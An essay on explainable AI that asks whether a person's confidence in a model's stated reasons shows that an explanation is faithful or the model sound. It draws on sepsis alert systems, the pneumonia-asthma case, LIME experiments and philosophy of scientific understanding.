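# Trust as a test of explanations: whether confidence in a model's reasons shows that an explanation is good

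## What it means to judge an explanation by trust

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. It exists because many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to answer, and banks, courts and hospitals use such models anyway. People want explanations so they can catch errors, check for discrimination and contest decisions that went against them. Many papers in the field also give trust as a reason. If an explanation is supposed to help people trust a model, it seems natural to grade it by how much trust it produces. Researchers show people the explanation, ask how confident they now feel, and treat higher confidence as a sign of a better explanation.

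### A sepsis alert with three reasons

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Such a model could help doctors, because sepsis has vague symptoms and accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model reads a patient's records, flags the patient as high risk and lists three reasons beside the score: high lactate in the blood, fast breathing and falling blood pressure. The doctor finds the reasons convincing and orders antibiotics. Some real products have similar displays. CLP Magazine's *Software for Rapid Sepsis Diagnosis Gets FDA De Novo Marketing Authorization* describes the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which US regulators authorised in 2024 and which shows how each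 of the patient's measurements went into the score.

What the doctor's conviction shows depends on what she has become convinced of. She may now believe that the patient has sepsis, because she would look for high lactate and fast breathing herself. She may believe that the score came from the lactate, the breathing and the blood pressure. Or she may believe that the model is good at spotting sepsis. A good reason to hold one of these beliefs can be no reason to hold the others.

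An *explanation* is an account, given to a person, of why a model produced a certain output. The three reasons on the screen explain the score, not the illness. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* (2026) cautions that its explanations describe how the model behaves and do not establish that any feature causes sepsis.

There are two common ways to get such an account, and *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* (2026) used both. One of its models adds up a separate effect for each measurement, so a reader can look up what a given age or breathing rate contributes. This is an *inherently interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to see directly how it works. Another of its models combines far too many decision trees to read, so the researchers used a separate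 procedure, called SHAP, to work out how much each measurement had moved the score. An explanation from a separate procedure, often run after the output, is a *post-hoc explanation*.

SHAP adds a model's inputs in different orders and averages how much each input changes the output. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% with none of a patient's values, 30% with the lactate alone, 20% with the breathing rate alone and 60% with both. Lactate adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its credit is 30. Breathing rate adds 10 or 30, so its credit is 20. The credits sum to the 50 points between 10% and 60%. The model didn't calculate its score by adding these credits, which is why one can ask how well a post-hoc explanation describes the model's computation.

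*Trust* is the doctor's confidence in the model, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. *Reliance* is acting on the model's alert. *Trustworthiness* is the model's actual fitness for the task, whatever she thinks of it. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people who worked through loan applications with an AI system gave it an average trust rating of 2.98 when it offered no explanation and 4.22 when it offered an interactive one. By themselves, these ratings don't show whether people relied on the system or whether it was trustworthy.

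### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish two properties that many papers had conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a system with an extra component that writes out reasons and was trained on human-written explanations. The component learns to write what a person would say, and nothing guarantees that its text matches what the rest of the system did. On the sepsis ward, such a component could list lactate, breathing and blood pressure because doctors usually cite them, while the score came from something else in the record. The doctor would find the screen as convincing as before. Jacovi and Goldberg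 write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

An explanation can also do its job by lowering trust in a model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Asthmatic patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A faithful explanation of the model would list asthma as a reason for low risk. A doctor would find that absurd, and she would be right to stop trusting the model for deciding whom to treat first.

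Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical terms may impress a lay reader where a doctor spots the flawed reasoning, and that the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to use. Faithfulness doesn't vary with the reader, but readers can't judge it just by looking at an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers use tests instead, which are described later. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a claim that a model is inherently interpretable also has to be checked.

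A reader's judgement also confuses the two properties in another way. If the screen had listed an odd reason, such as the day of the week, the doctor could not tell whether the model really used it or the explanation had misreported a sensible model. If the screen lists sensible reasons, the doctor cannot tell whether the model really used them or the explanation has misreported a flawed model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, relays the blunter claim that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness.

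An explanation can also be faithful and convincing when the model itself is poor. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the medical-records software that Epic sells to hospitals, shows how this could happen. Its 50 inputs include medication orders, as Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked its scores for 77,000 adult patients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. They measured how often the tool gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where guessing would score 50%. The tool scored 87% over the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the data reflect clinicians'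 own belief that a patient might have sepsis.

A perfectly faithful explanation of a score like that might cite the doctor's orders for a blood culture and antibiotics. She would agree at once, since she ordered them because she suspected sepsis. The explanation would be true and convincing, but the score would add nothing to what she already thought. In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that organisations using the same model in other workflows had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Both findings could be right, because an alert that comes after one doctor already suspects sepsis might still prompt the whole team to act.

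### What "trust" is supposed to mean

When papers began to give trust as the purpose of interpretability, Lipton asked what the word meant. He found several possible meanings, with quite different requirements.

Trust might mean confidence that the model will perform well. In that case, Lipton observes, a sufficiently accurate model would be demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. The doctor would need the model's track record rather than three reasons. Trust might instead be subjective, so that a person feels more at ease with a model she understands, even if the understanding is of no use to her. It might be confidence that the model will do well at the real task in real conditions, when these differ from what its designers trained it for. Lipton's example is crime forecasting for police patrols, where people may trust a model to predict accurately and still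 not trust it to account for racial bias in its data, or for its own part in sending more officers to places that are already over-policed. Or trust might be a willingness to hand over control. Then it matters *which* cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If it fails only where doctors fail too, nothing is lost by handing over control, but if it misses patients whom any doctor would catch, someone should still supervise it.

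The Epic figures suggest that the first of these readings is slipperier than it looks. Someone who asked only about accuracy could have heard "87%" and gone away satisfied. The trouble lay in which predictions went into the number, and that is a question about real conditions of use. So Lipton's point seems right with a proviso: accuracy is enough if somebody has measured it on the cases that matter. The Michigan researchers did that by cutting the data differently, without explaining any individual score. (An explanation that said "blood culture ordered" might have given someone the idea of doing so sooner, which is a fair argument for having one.)

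A questionnaire directly measures only how at ease a person feels. The other meanings of trust depend on facts about the model, which the person's confidence may or may not reflect.

### Three versions of the confidence criterion

The *confidence criterion* is the rule that an explanation is better the more confidence it gives people in the model's reasons. Researchers seldom state this rule outright, but what they count as a result reflects it. *CausalXRL* (2026), which explains the behaviour of AI agents with small causal models, asked participants whether its explanations helped them understand, satisfied them and contained enough information. Average ratings ranged from 4.38 to 4.63, and the paper takes them to show that participants found the explanations highly effective. It assessed trust in the same way, with statements such as "I am confident that the agents will act in accordance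 with the explanations provided." The ratings are good evidence of what participants felt. What else they show depends on which of three claims we take the criterion to be.

The strongest claim is that confidence *makes* an explanation good, much as being funny makes a joke good. Few researchers would accept this, though some definitions lean towards it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists plausibility among the properties an explanation should have, and describes it as fitting human expectations, partly for the sake of acceptance. Because the claim is about what goodness consists in, one clear counterexample refutes it. Two screens might show a doctor the same three reasons for a score and convince her equally, even though those reasons produced the score on the first screen and an order for a blood culture produced it on the second. Anyone who thinks the first explanation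 is better must reject the claim. The asthma case is an even stronger counterexample, because there the better explanation destroys confidence. Jacovi and Goldberg explain why in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). The person asking wants to understand how the decision came about, and persuading her that it was correct is a different goal, even when it *was* correct. A defender could reply that only a fully informed doctor's confidence counts, but then the facts she knows would make the explanation good, and her confidence would only be a sign of them.

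That is the second claim, that confidence is a *sign* of a good explanation. It is more modest and much more common. *BOBM* (2026), which describes a sepsis model, presents the match between its most influential features and clinical guidelines as a help to doctors in validating the medical rationale. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* (2025), whose model predicts deaths in intensive care, reads a similar match as support for the model's clinical validity. There is something in this, since a model that ran on room numbers would presumably fail such a check. But a sign is only worth something if it appears more often when the thing is there than when it isn't. In terms of probability:

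odds(good, given that she is convinced) = odds(good) × P(convinced | good) / P(convinced | bad)

If doctors find 80% of both faithful and unfaithful explanations convincing, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and a doctor's conviction is no evidence that an explanation is faithful. If they find 80% of faithful explanations convincing but only 20% of unfaithful ones, the ratio is 4, and a doctor's conviction raises an even chance that the explanation is faithful to 80%. Evidence that the ratio is close to 1 would therefore refute the claim that conviction is evidence of faithfulness.

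Some evidence suggests that people's trust in an explanation does not show that it is good. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people saw a chatbot's answers one at a time and rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with faithful ones. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people compared pairs of answers of unequal quality, and many preferred the worse answer when it was clearer or more detailed. Neither result shows how an experienced doctor would judge a sepsis alert, and she could well judge it differently from a patient reading the same screen.

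Even if the fraction is favourable, it doesn't show what the confidence indicates. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions. Their confidence would be a decent guide to whether an answer was right, but it wouldn't help them tell how the system had reached it, because every explanation would be made up. Anyone who defends the second claim has to say whether confidence indicates a faithful explanation or a correct output, and then test that.

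The third claim is a practical one, that confidence is the *goal*, because a model can't help patients if doctors ignore it. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, says that if the purpose is to generate trust, then simplicity, generality and coherence may matter as much as the likelihood that the explanation is true, or even more. Medical papers often justify explanations by the need for clinicians to accept the model. *Machine learning-based risk prediction model for sepsis development* (2026) says it used SHAP because practitioners typically resist models they can't interpret, and *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022) cites research in which physicians did not trust predictions whose logic they did not understand.

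One way to refute this claim is to show that people accept a model for reasons other than its explanations. The evidence on TREWS, a sepsis alert that hospitals in Maryland and the District of Columbia adopted widely, is mixed. Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, written for the American Medical Association, reports the developers' guess that doctors took it up because it told them which factors had triggered each alert. But the 20 doctors and nurses interviewed in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) cited their own experience with the alerts, the endorsement of colleagues and studies that had validated the system. None fully understood the machine learning behind it, some had a wrong picture of it, and they did not think that knowing its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They all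 used the system at a single hospital where adoption was high, so the interviews are weak evidence about doctors who refuse such a tool outright.

The other way is to ask what the acceptance is for. The hospital wants doctors to accept the model because it wants fewer patients to die, and more acceptance of a bad model works against that. The goal then has to be *warranted trust*, which is trust caused by the model's actual fitness. A confidence rating doesn't show whether trust is warranted. For this reason, Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that designers should calibrate people's trust to how the model behaves instead of maximising it. He also holds that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and the TREWS interviews seem to support the claim that it isn't necessary.

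## The argument that explanations give grounds for trust in high-stakes decisions

A hospital that wants its doctors' trust to be warranted has to give them grounds for it. Many researchers think explanations can do this, and that they matter most where a mistake could cost someone's life or liberty. At its strongest, their argument goes like this:

1. A model can score well in tests and still have faults that matter in use.
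2. An explanation shows the model's reasons.
3. A competent person can recognise bad reasons.
4. So if a competent person has inspected the model's reasons and is confident in them, her confidence is evidence that the model is sound.

A sound model here is one that works well for reasons that will still hold where people use it. The conclusion is narrower than the confidence criterion because it covers only confidence that comes from inspecting the model's reasons. It treats that confidence as evidence about the model.

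Kim (2015) wrote in *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration* that systems for serious decisions, such as medical ones, must be transparent to earn experts' trust and be adopted. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave a fuller version of this argument in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs. In their example, a doctor sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu and can then use her own knowledge to accept or reject the prediction.

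The argument is still current. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) holds that experts can come to trust a model more if the inputs that matter most to it are the ones they would expect, because it then resembles a model they already trust. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) argues that patients have to trust doctors who rely on models, and that models that can't provide intelligible reasons could erode that chain of trust. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) says the idea that explanation leads to understanding and understanding to trust is intuitive and has driven much of the research, but also has limits.

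### "The doctor just won't accept that"

The practical argument that doctors won't act on unexplained predictions could be right even if explanations weren't evidence of anything. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, replies that this argument is a poor foundation for a field of research. Someone first has to ask what doctors won't accept, what they want instead, and whether providing it is reasonable and feasible. He uses lending as an example. People may be uneasy that a program that doesn't know what a loan is decides who gets one. No explanation would remove that objection, because the program still wouldn't know what a loan is.

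Lipton also criticizes people who say that human decisions are just as opaque. He points out that humans can explain what they do by drawing on what they know about the world, and people who doubt this still ask others for reasons. He complains that researchers kept invoking doctors but seldom consulted them.

In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 42 of 46 radiologists and trainees said that explainability was necessary for trust. But when they chose what would make a model explainable or trustworthy, they mostly picked a way to give feedback and openness about how developers had prepared the data and trained the model, neither of which explains a particular diagnosis. If a model contradicted their own diagnosis, most said they would look for more information before deciding, and 26 said they would study the model's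 explanation. Only three said they would not trust its diagnosis at all.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that opaque AI systems go unused in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on their behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. He hopes better interpretability will help people set limits on the possible errors. Nobody could tell from a doctor's confidence in a system whether those limits hold.

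### What a test score can hide

Developers usually test a model on data they held back from training. If both sets of data share a quirk, a model can rely on it and still pass the test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about atheism or Christianity, then trained a second version after removing many of the words that wouldn't be a useful guide elsewhere. On held-back messages from the same groups, the original was right 94.0% of the time and the cleaned version 88.6%, so the original looked better. But on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the original was right only 57.3% of the time, not much better than guessing, and the cleaned version was right 69.0% of the time.

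LIME showed that the original classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages came from the atheism group.

A strange word in an explanation is a good prompt to collect better test data, such as the web pages. A sceptic could fairly reply that the web pages exposed the fault without any explanation, so the lesson is to test on better data, but someone has to think of collecting it. Better data may also be hard to get. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention an example from fertility medicine in which many obvious cases in the test had inflated a model's score. They argue that if people can't trust the reported figures, interpretability becomes a crucial way to judge the model.

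### Reading and judging the reasons

An explanation can expose a fault only if it describes the model correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this and argue for explanations that are "faithful and intelligible". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that a post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful. If it matched the model perfectly, she says, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time and nobody knows when, so she concludes that one can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That conclusion goes too far, because an explanation that is right 90% of the time is worth having unless its errors fall on the unusual cases where a doctor most needs it.

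Rudin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that two models can make almost the same predictions for different reasons. In the criminal-justice data she discusses, age and criminal history correlate with race. A rule that uses race could therefore closely reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history, but it would be a false account of why the model rated a defendant as dangerous. She wants courts and hospitals to use inherently interpretable models, which provide their own explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues think such models suit some fields but not others, since a model with five to ten inputs is of little use for text. Rudin replies that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as many medical records do.

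People also have to be able to recognise a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people without expertise in machine learning through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They showed them explanations from the atheism classifier and asked which words it should stop using. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, each taking under four minutes, the classifier did much better on the web pages. The participants largely agreed on which words to delete. Of about 200 deleted words, 174 were each picked by at least half of the participants.

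Ordinary knowledge of religion was enough for that task, but medicine requires more. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, found that senior clinicians treated the system's outputs as hypotheses and kept going back to the underlying data. Junior clinicians relied on the system to help them get through large amounts of data. Palod and colleagues note that people who already know the answer to a question can check an AI's answer without any explanation. Explanations should therefore be most useful to people who couldn't have made the prediction themselves but know enough to recognise a silly reason for it.

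### The pneumonia model

The two cases that best support the argument are historical. The older one began in the mid-1990s, when a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records, a neural network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a weight.

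Another model in the project learned rules that anyone could read, including the asthma pattern that Lipton cites. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a project member's account, says that the team showed this rule to the doctors, who decided after some thought that the pattern was probably real. The aggressive treatment that explained it was usually intensive care.

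An ordinary test couldn't have revealed the problem, because the pattern also held in the test records and learning it improved a model's score. But if the hospitals had used the model as planned and sent asthmatic patients home because of its predictions, they would have taken away the care that had kept such patients alive.

The team knew several ways to correct how a neural network handled asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They gave up on the neural networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

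Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They used a newer kind of readable model that adds up separate risk scores for 46 inputs and ten pairs of inputs, and shows each score as a graph. On the patients held back for testing, it ranked a patient who died above one who survived 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here. The asthma pattern appeared again, and an expert could remove it or redraw its graph. The model also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

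The case is good evidence that readable reasons can expose a fault that testing misses, but weaker evidence that people can trust a model when they find nothing wrong with its reasons. The original project used readable models and still did not recognise the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. No one inspected the neural networks' reasons. The team inferred from a rule in a different model that the networks had learned the same thing from the same data.

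### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the other case, a 2016 experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

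The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that contributed to the prediction, and repeated the questions.

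| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped students find the fault, though some of the change could have come from a second look at the photographs. At the end, three students still trusted the classifier and only two failed to mention the snow, so at least one mentioned the snow and trusted the classifier anyway.

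A more serious limitation is that the students never saw a sound classifier. They might have trusted one after seeing its explanations, or highlighted patches of a photograph might make any classifier look dubious to someone who has just taken a course on how classifiers go wrong. The experiment does not show which is true.

In both cases, explanation helped by lowering trust. Rudin and colleagues state a general principle that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". The evidence that explanations raise trust when they should is weaker. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which a neural network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They say this explanation enhances trust in the network because it shows that the mistake was reasonable. They may be right, but one reasonable mistake is weak evidence that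 the network deserves trust.

### How much a convincing explanation proves

Bayes' rule, the principle behind the odds formula above, also shows how much a doctor's confidence can prove about the model itself. Suppose a hospital considers 100 models, of which 80 are sound. A doctor inspects explanations from each. They convince her for 90% of the sound models and 70% of the unsound ones, which makes 72 sound models and 14 unsound ones. If she finds a model convincing, the probability that it is sound is therefore 72 out of 86, or about 84%:

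P(sound | convinced) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.84

Before she looked, the probability that the model was sound was 80%, so her confidence has added only four points. The explanations fail to convince her about eight sound models and six unsound ones. When she is unconvinced, the probability that the model is sound falls to 8 out of 14, or about 57%.

Her doubts are more informative than her confidence here because they are rarer. She finds most models convincing, whether or not they are sound, so her confidence is weak evidence that a model is sound. This fits the two historical cases, where the useful discovery was a bad reason. But her doubts don't justify rejecting a model outright, since eight of the 14 models she doubts are sound. She would do better to investigate further, as most of the radiologists said they would.

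The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on one of them. The table below changes only how often unsound models convince her.

| Unsound models that convince her | Probability of soundness if convinced | Probability of soundness if unconvinced |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 84% | 57% |
| 40% | 90% | 40% |
| 10% | 97% | 31% |

The argument therefore succeeds only if unsound models convince her much less often than sound ones do.

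In the husky experiment, the measured rate at which the unsound classifier still convinced students after they saw the explanations was 11% (3 of 27). That would put the experiment near the bottom row if sound classifiers convinced 90% of students, but nobody measured that rate. The atheism experiment came closer to measuring it, because participants saw explanations from the better and worse classifiers side by side and were good at picking the better one. However, choosing between two models is easier than judging one alone, and the researchers had made the better model by removing the sort of words that people would find odd.

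A doctor also meets a different mix of faults from the one in these experiments. If developers inspect a model's reasons before they sell it, they will probably catch a model that just detects snow. The unsound models that reach a hospital will then tend to be those whose reasons look sensible, and these will convince her more often. Asking more doctors may not help much, because colleagues with the same training are likely to miss the same faults.

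## Why a wrong explanation can feel right

A doctor's confidence in an explanation is weaker evidence that the explanation is good if bad ones often convince her too. How often they do depends on what makes an explanation convincing, which philosophers of science were debating long before computers were asked to explain their outputs. They study the *sense of understanding*, the feeling that an explanation has made something clear, whether or not it has. Charles Peirce wrote in 1908 that people turn a good explanation back and forth "like a key in a lock".

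For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought the feeling that an explanation is right fell outside their subject. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) recounts Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 view that to explain an event is to derive it from a general law and the circumstances. The derivation might bring a feeling of familiarity, but an explanation could be good without that feeling or bad despite it. Later philosophers wanted to link explanation more closely to understanding, which raised the question of whether the feeling was evidence of anything.

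### Ptolemy, Galen and the alchemists

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that scientists and laypeople take the feeling of understanding as a cue that an explanation is correct, and that they shouldn't. His evidence begins with people who felt sure and were wrong. The astronomer Ptolemy put the earth at the centre of the universe, and saw no point in asking why heavy objects move towards the centre, because he considered the earth's position so clearly established. The physician Galen attributed melancholy to black bile. Alchemists must have had the same feeling of understanding. One of them, Paracelsus, claimed to have found a universal medicine that had cured leprosy, dropsy and cancer.

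These cases show that the feeling of understanding isn't sufficient for a good explanation, and Trout argues that it isn't necessary either. Someone can know the physical principle that keeps a plane in the air and see that it applies, yet never feel that they understand why planes fly. People also learn a lot without noticing. In one line of experiments, participants listened to words from several speakers over several days. They later recognised words faster and more accurately when they heard them in the same voices, although they didn't know they had been learning the voices. Trout counts this as a form of understanding, but the plane is the better example because recognising a voice doesn't explain anything.

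He concedes that the feeling has sometimes accompanied very secure explanations. Darwin found it satisfying that natural selection could explain the origin and distribution of species. The physicist Jean Perrin wrote of his wonder when widely different phenomena yielded the same magnitude for molecules, and concluded that molecules almost certainly existed. But Perrin based his confidence on the agreement of independent measurements, which other people could check and which would have been equally good evidence if he had felt nothing.

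Trout says the feeling could be a reason to believe an explanation only if it went along with accuracy more often than not, and he denies that it does. The historical examples can't show that he is right. As with the doctor, we need to compare how often true explanations feel right with how often false ones do, and a list of confident failures gives neither rate. The list is also skewed, because people remember false theories that persuaded somebody important, while false ideas that felt wrong to their inventors probably left no trace. The examples of Ptolemy and Galen prove that the feeling can mislead, but not that it is worthless.

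### Hindsight and overconfidence

Trout's second line of evidence comes from psychology. He argues that the sense of understanding comes partly from two biases that would operate whether or not an explanation was true.

One reason is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trip, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened, and lower for events they thought had not. After three to six months, 84% showed the bias.

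Trout thinks anyone who explains something is in the same position, because explanation usually starts from a known outcome. An investigator who reads the cockpit transcript of a crashed plane may find a tired crew, bad weather and a misheard instruction, which together seem to make the crash inevitable. But crews are often tired and the weather is often bad, and most of those flights land safely. Knowing that the plane crashed makes the causes she picked out look more powerful than they were, and the investigator feels that she understands the crash.

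The other bias is *overconfidence*. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people about common causes of death in the United States and had them state the odds that their answers were right. Someone who gives odds of 100 to 1 should be right about 99% of the time. Trout reports that people who gave those odds were right 73% of the time, and that even when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Other researchers have found overconfidence in physicists, economists and demographers reasoning about their own subjects.

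These numbers don't quite support Trout's conclusion. The people who gave the more extreme odds were far too confident, but they were also right more often, so their confidence still carried some information. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads ten kilos too heavy can still show which of two people weighs more. The feeling would be no evidence at all only if it were equally strong for right and wrong answers.

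Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, raises a different objection, that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations. Trout relies instead on a general human tendency to be overconfident, and some psychologists had already criticised the theory and methods behind that claim. If they are right, Trout's argument is seriously weakened. Naming a cause of death is also a different task from judging an account of why something happens. There are, however, experiments on the second task.

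### Explaining a zip

Most people would say they know roughly how a zip works. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested what happens when people have to explain it in detail.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which participants first learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations for four of them. Next they tried to answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, and finally they read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski adds that after each of these stages, participants rated again how well they had understood the item at the start.

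The ratings fell sharply at each stage, and many participants were shocked by how little they knew. Psychologists call this overestimate of one's own knowledge the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports the same illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people were fairly good at judging how well they knew facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as how to cook pasta. They overestimated themselves much more when asked how something works. This difference is hard to explain if writing about any topic could make a person equally modest. The illusion seems to be a particular weakness in judging explanations, separate from general overconfidence. Consistent with this, Körner and colleagues found that making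 participants feel powerful increased general overconfidence but had only a small effect on the illusion.

Keil suggested four causes, which Ylikoski summarises:

- People mistake what they could work out by looking at an object for what they carry in their heads. A bicycle seems easy to understand partly because its chain is in plain view.
- Explanations have levels. Someone who learns that brakes stop a car gets a rush of insight, and assumes that she also understands the brake lines and pads.
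- It is hard to say in advance what a complete explanation would contain, so people can't easily test whether they have one. With a capital city, they either know the name or they don't.
- People rarely explain how things work, so they seldom find out that they can't.

Later researchers have added to the list. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, a person who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect her phone, and if she can do that, she may feel she knows how the speaker works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may think they already know things they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI. It also suggests that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when they believe its source knows a great deal.

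The zip experiment is limited here because participants rated what they already believed about zips, whereas a doctor reading a list of reasons judges an explanation that someone else has supplied. Participants became less confident after writing their own explanation and less confident still after reading an expert's, probably because it showed them what they had left out. An explanation with gaps that readers can't see might well make them more confident. The experiment didn't test this, but Keil's point about levels suggests it, since people who understand what they can observe of a phenomenon assume that they also understand the mechanism underneath. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* applies the same idea to teaching.

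### De Regt's reply, and what the quarrel is about

In *Making sense of understanding*, De Regt (2004) defended a pragmatic notion of understanding, which depends on who is doing the understanding and what they can do with a theory. He argued that understanding in this sense plays a part in gaining knowledge. He rejected the view, which he attributed to Trout, that since the feeling of understanding is unreliable, philosophers should stop talking about understanding and ask only whether explanations are true.

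De Regt says that knowing the physical principle and the relevant conditions isn't enough to explain why a plane stays up. Someone also needs the skill to put them together. He says a scientist can use that skill only with a theory she finds *intelligible*, meaning that its features help her build models with it. He counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can see, without exact calculation, what sort of consequences it will have. De Regt (2015) goes further and says that the crucial condition for understanding is that the theory is intelligible, not that it is true. This lets him say that scientists gain understanding from models they know to be idealised or even fictional.

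Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that de Regt had fundamentally misread him. He said he had distinguished genuine understanding from counterfeit understanding and criticized the habit of mistaking one for the other, but had never called understanding irrelevant. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (Newman, 2012) lists Trout's three conditions for genuine understanding, none of which requires a feeling. The belief must be at least approximately true, the person must have enough related theoretical knowledge, and a reliable process must have produced the belief.

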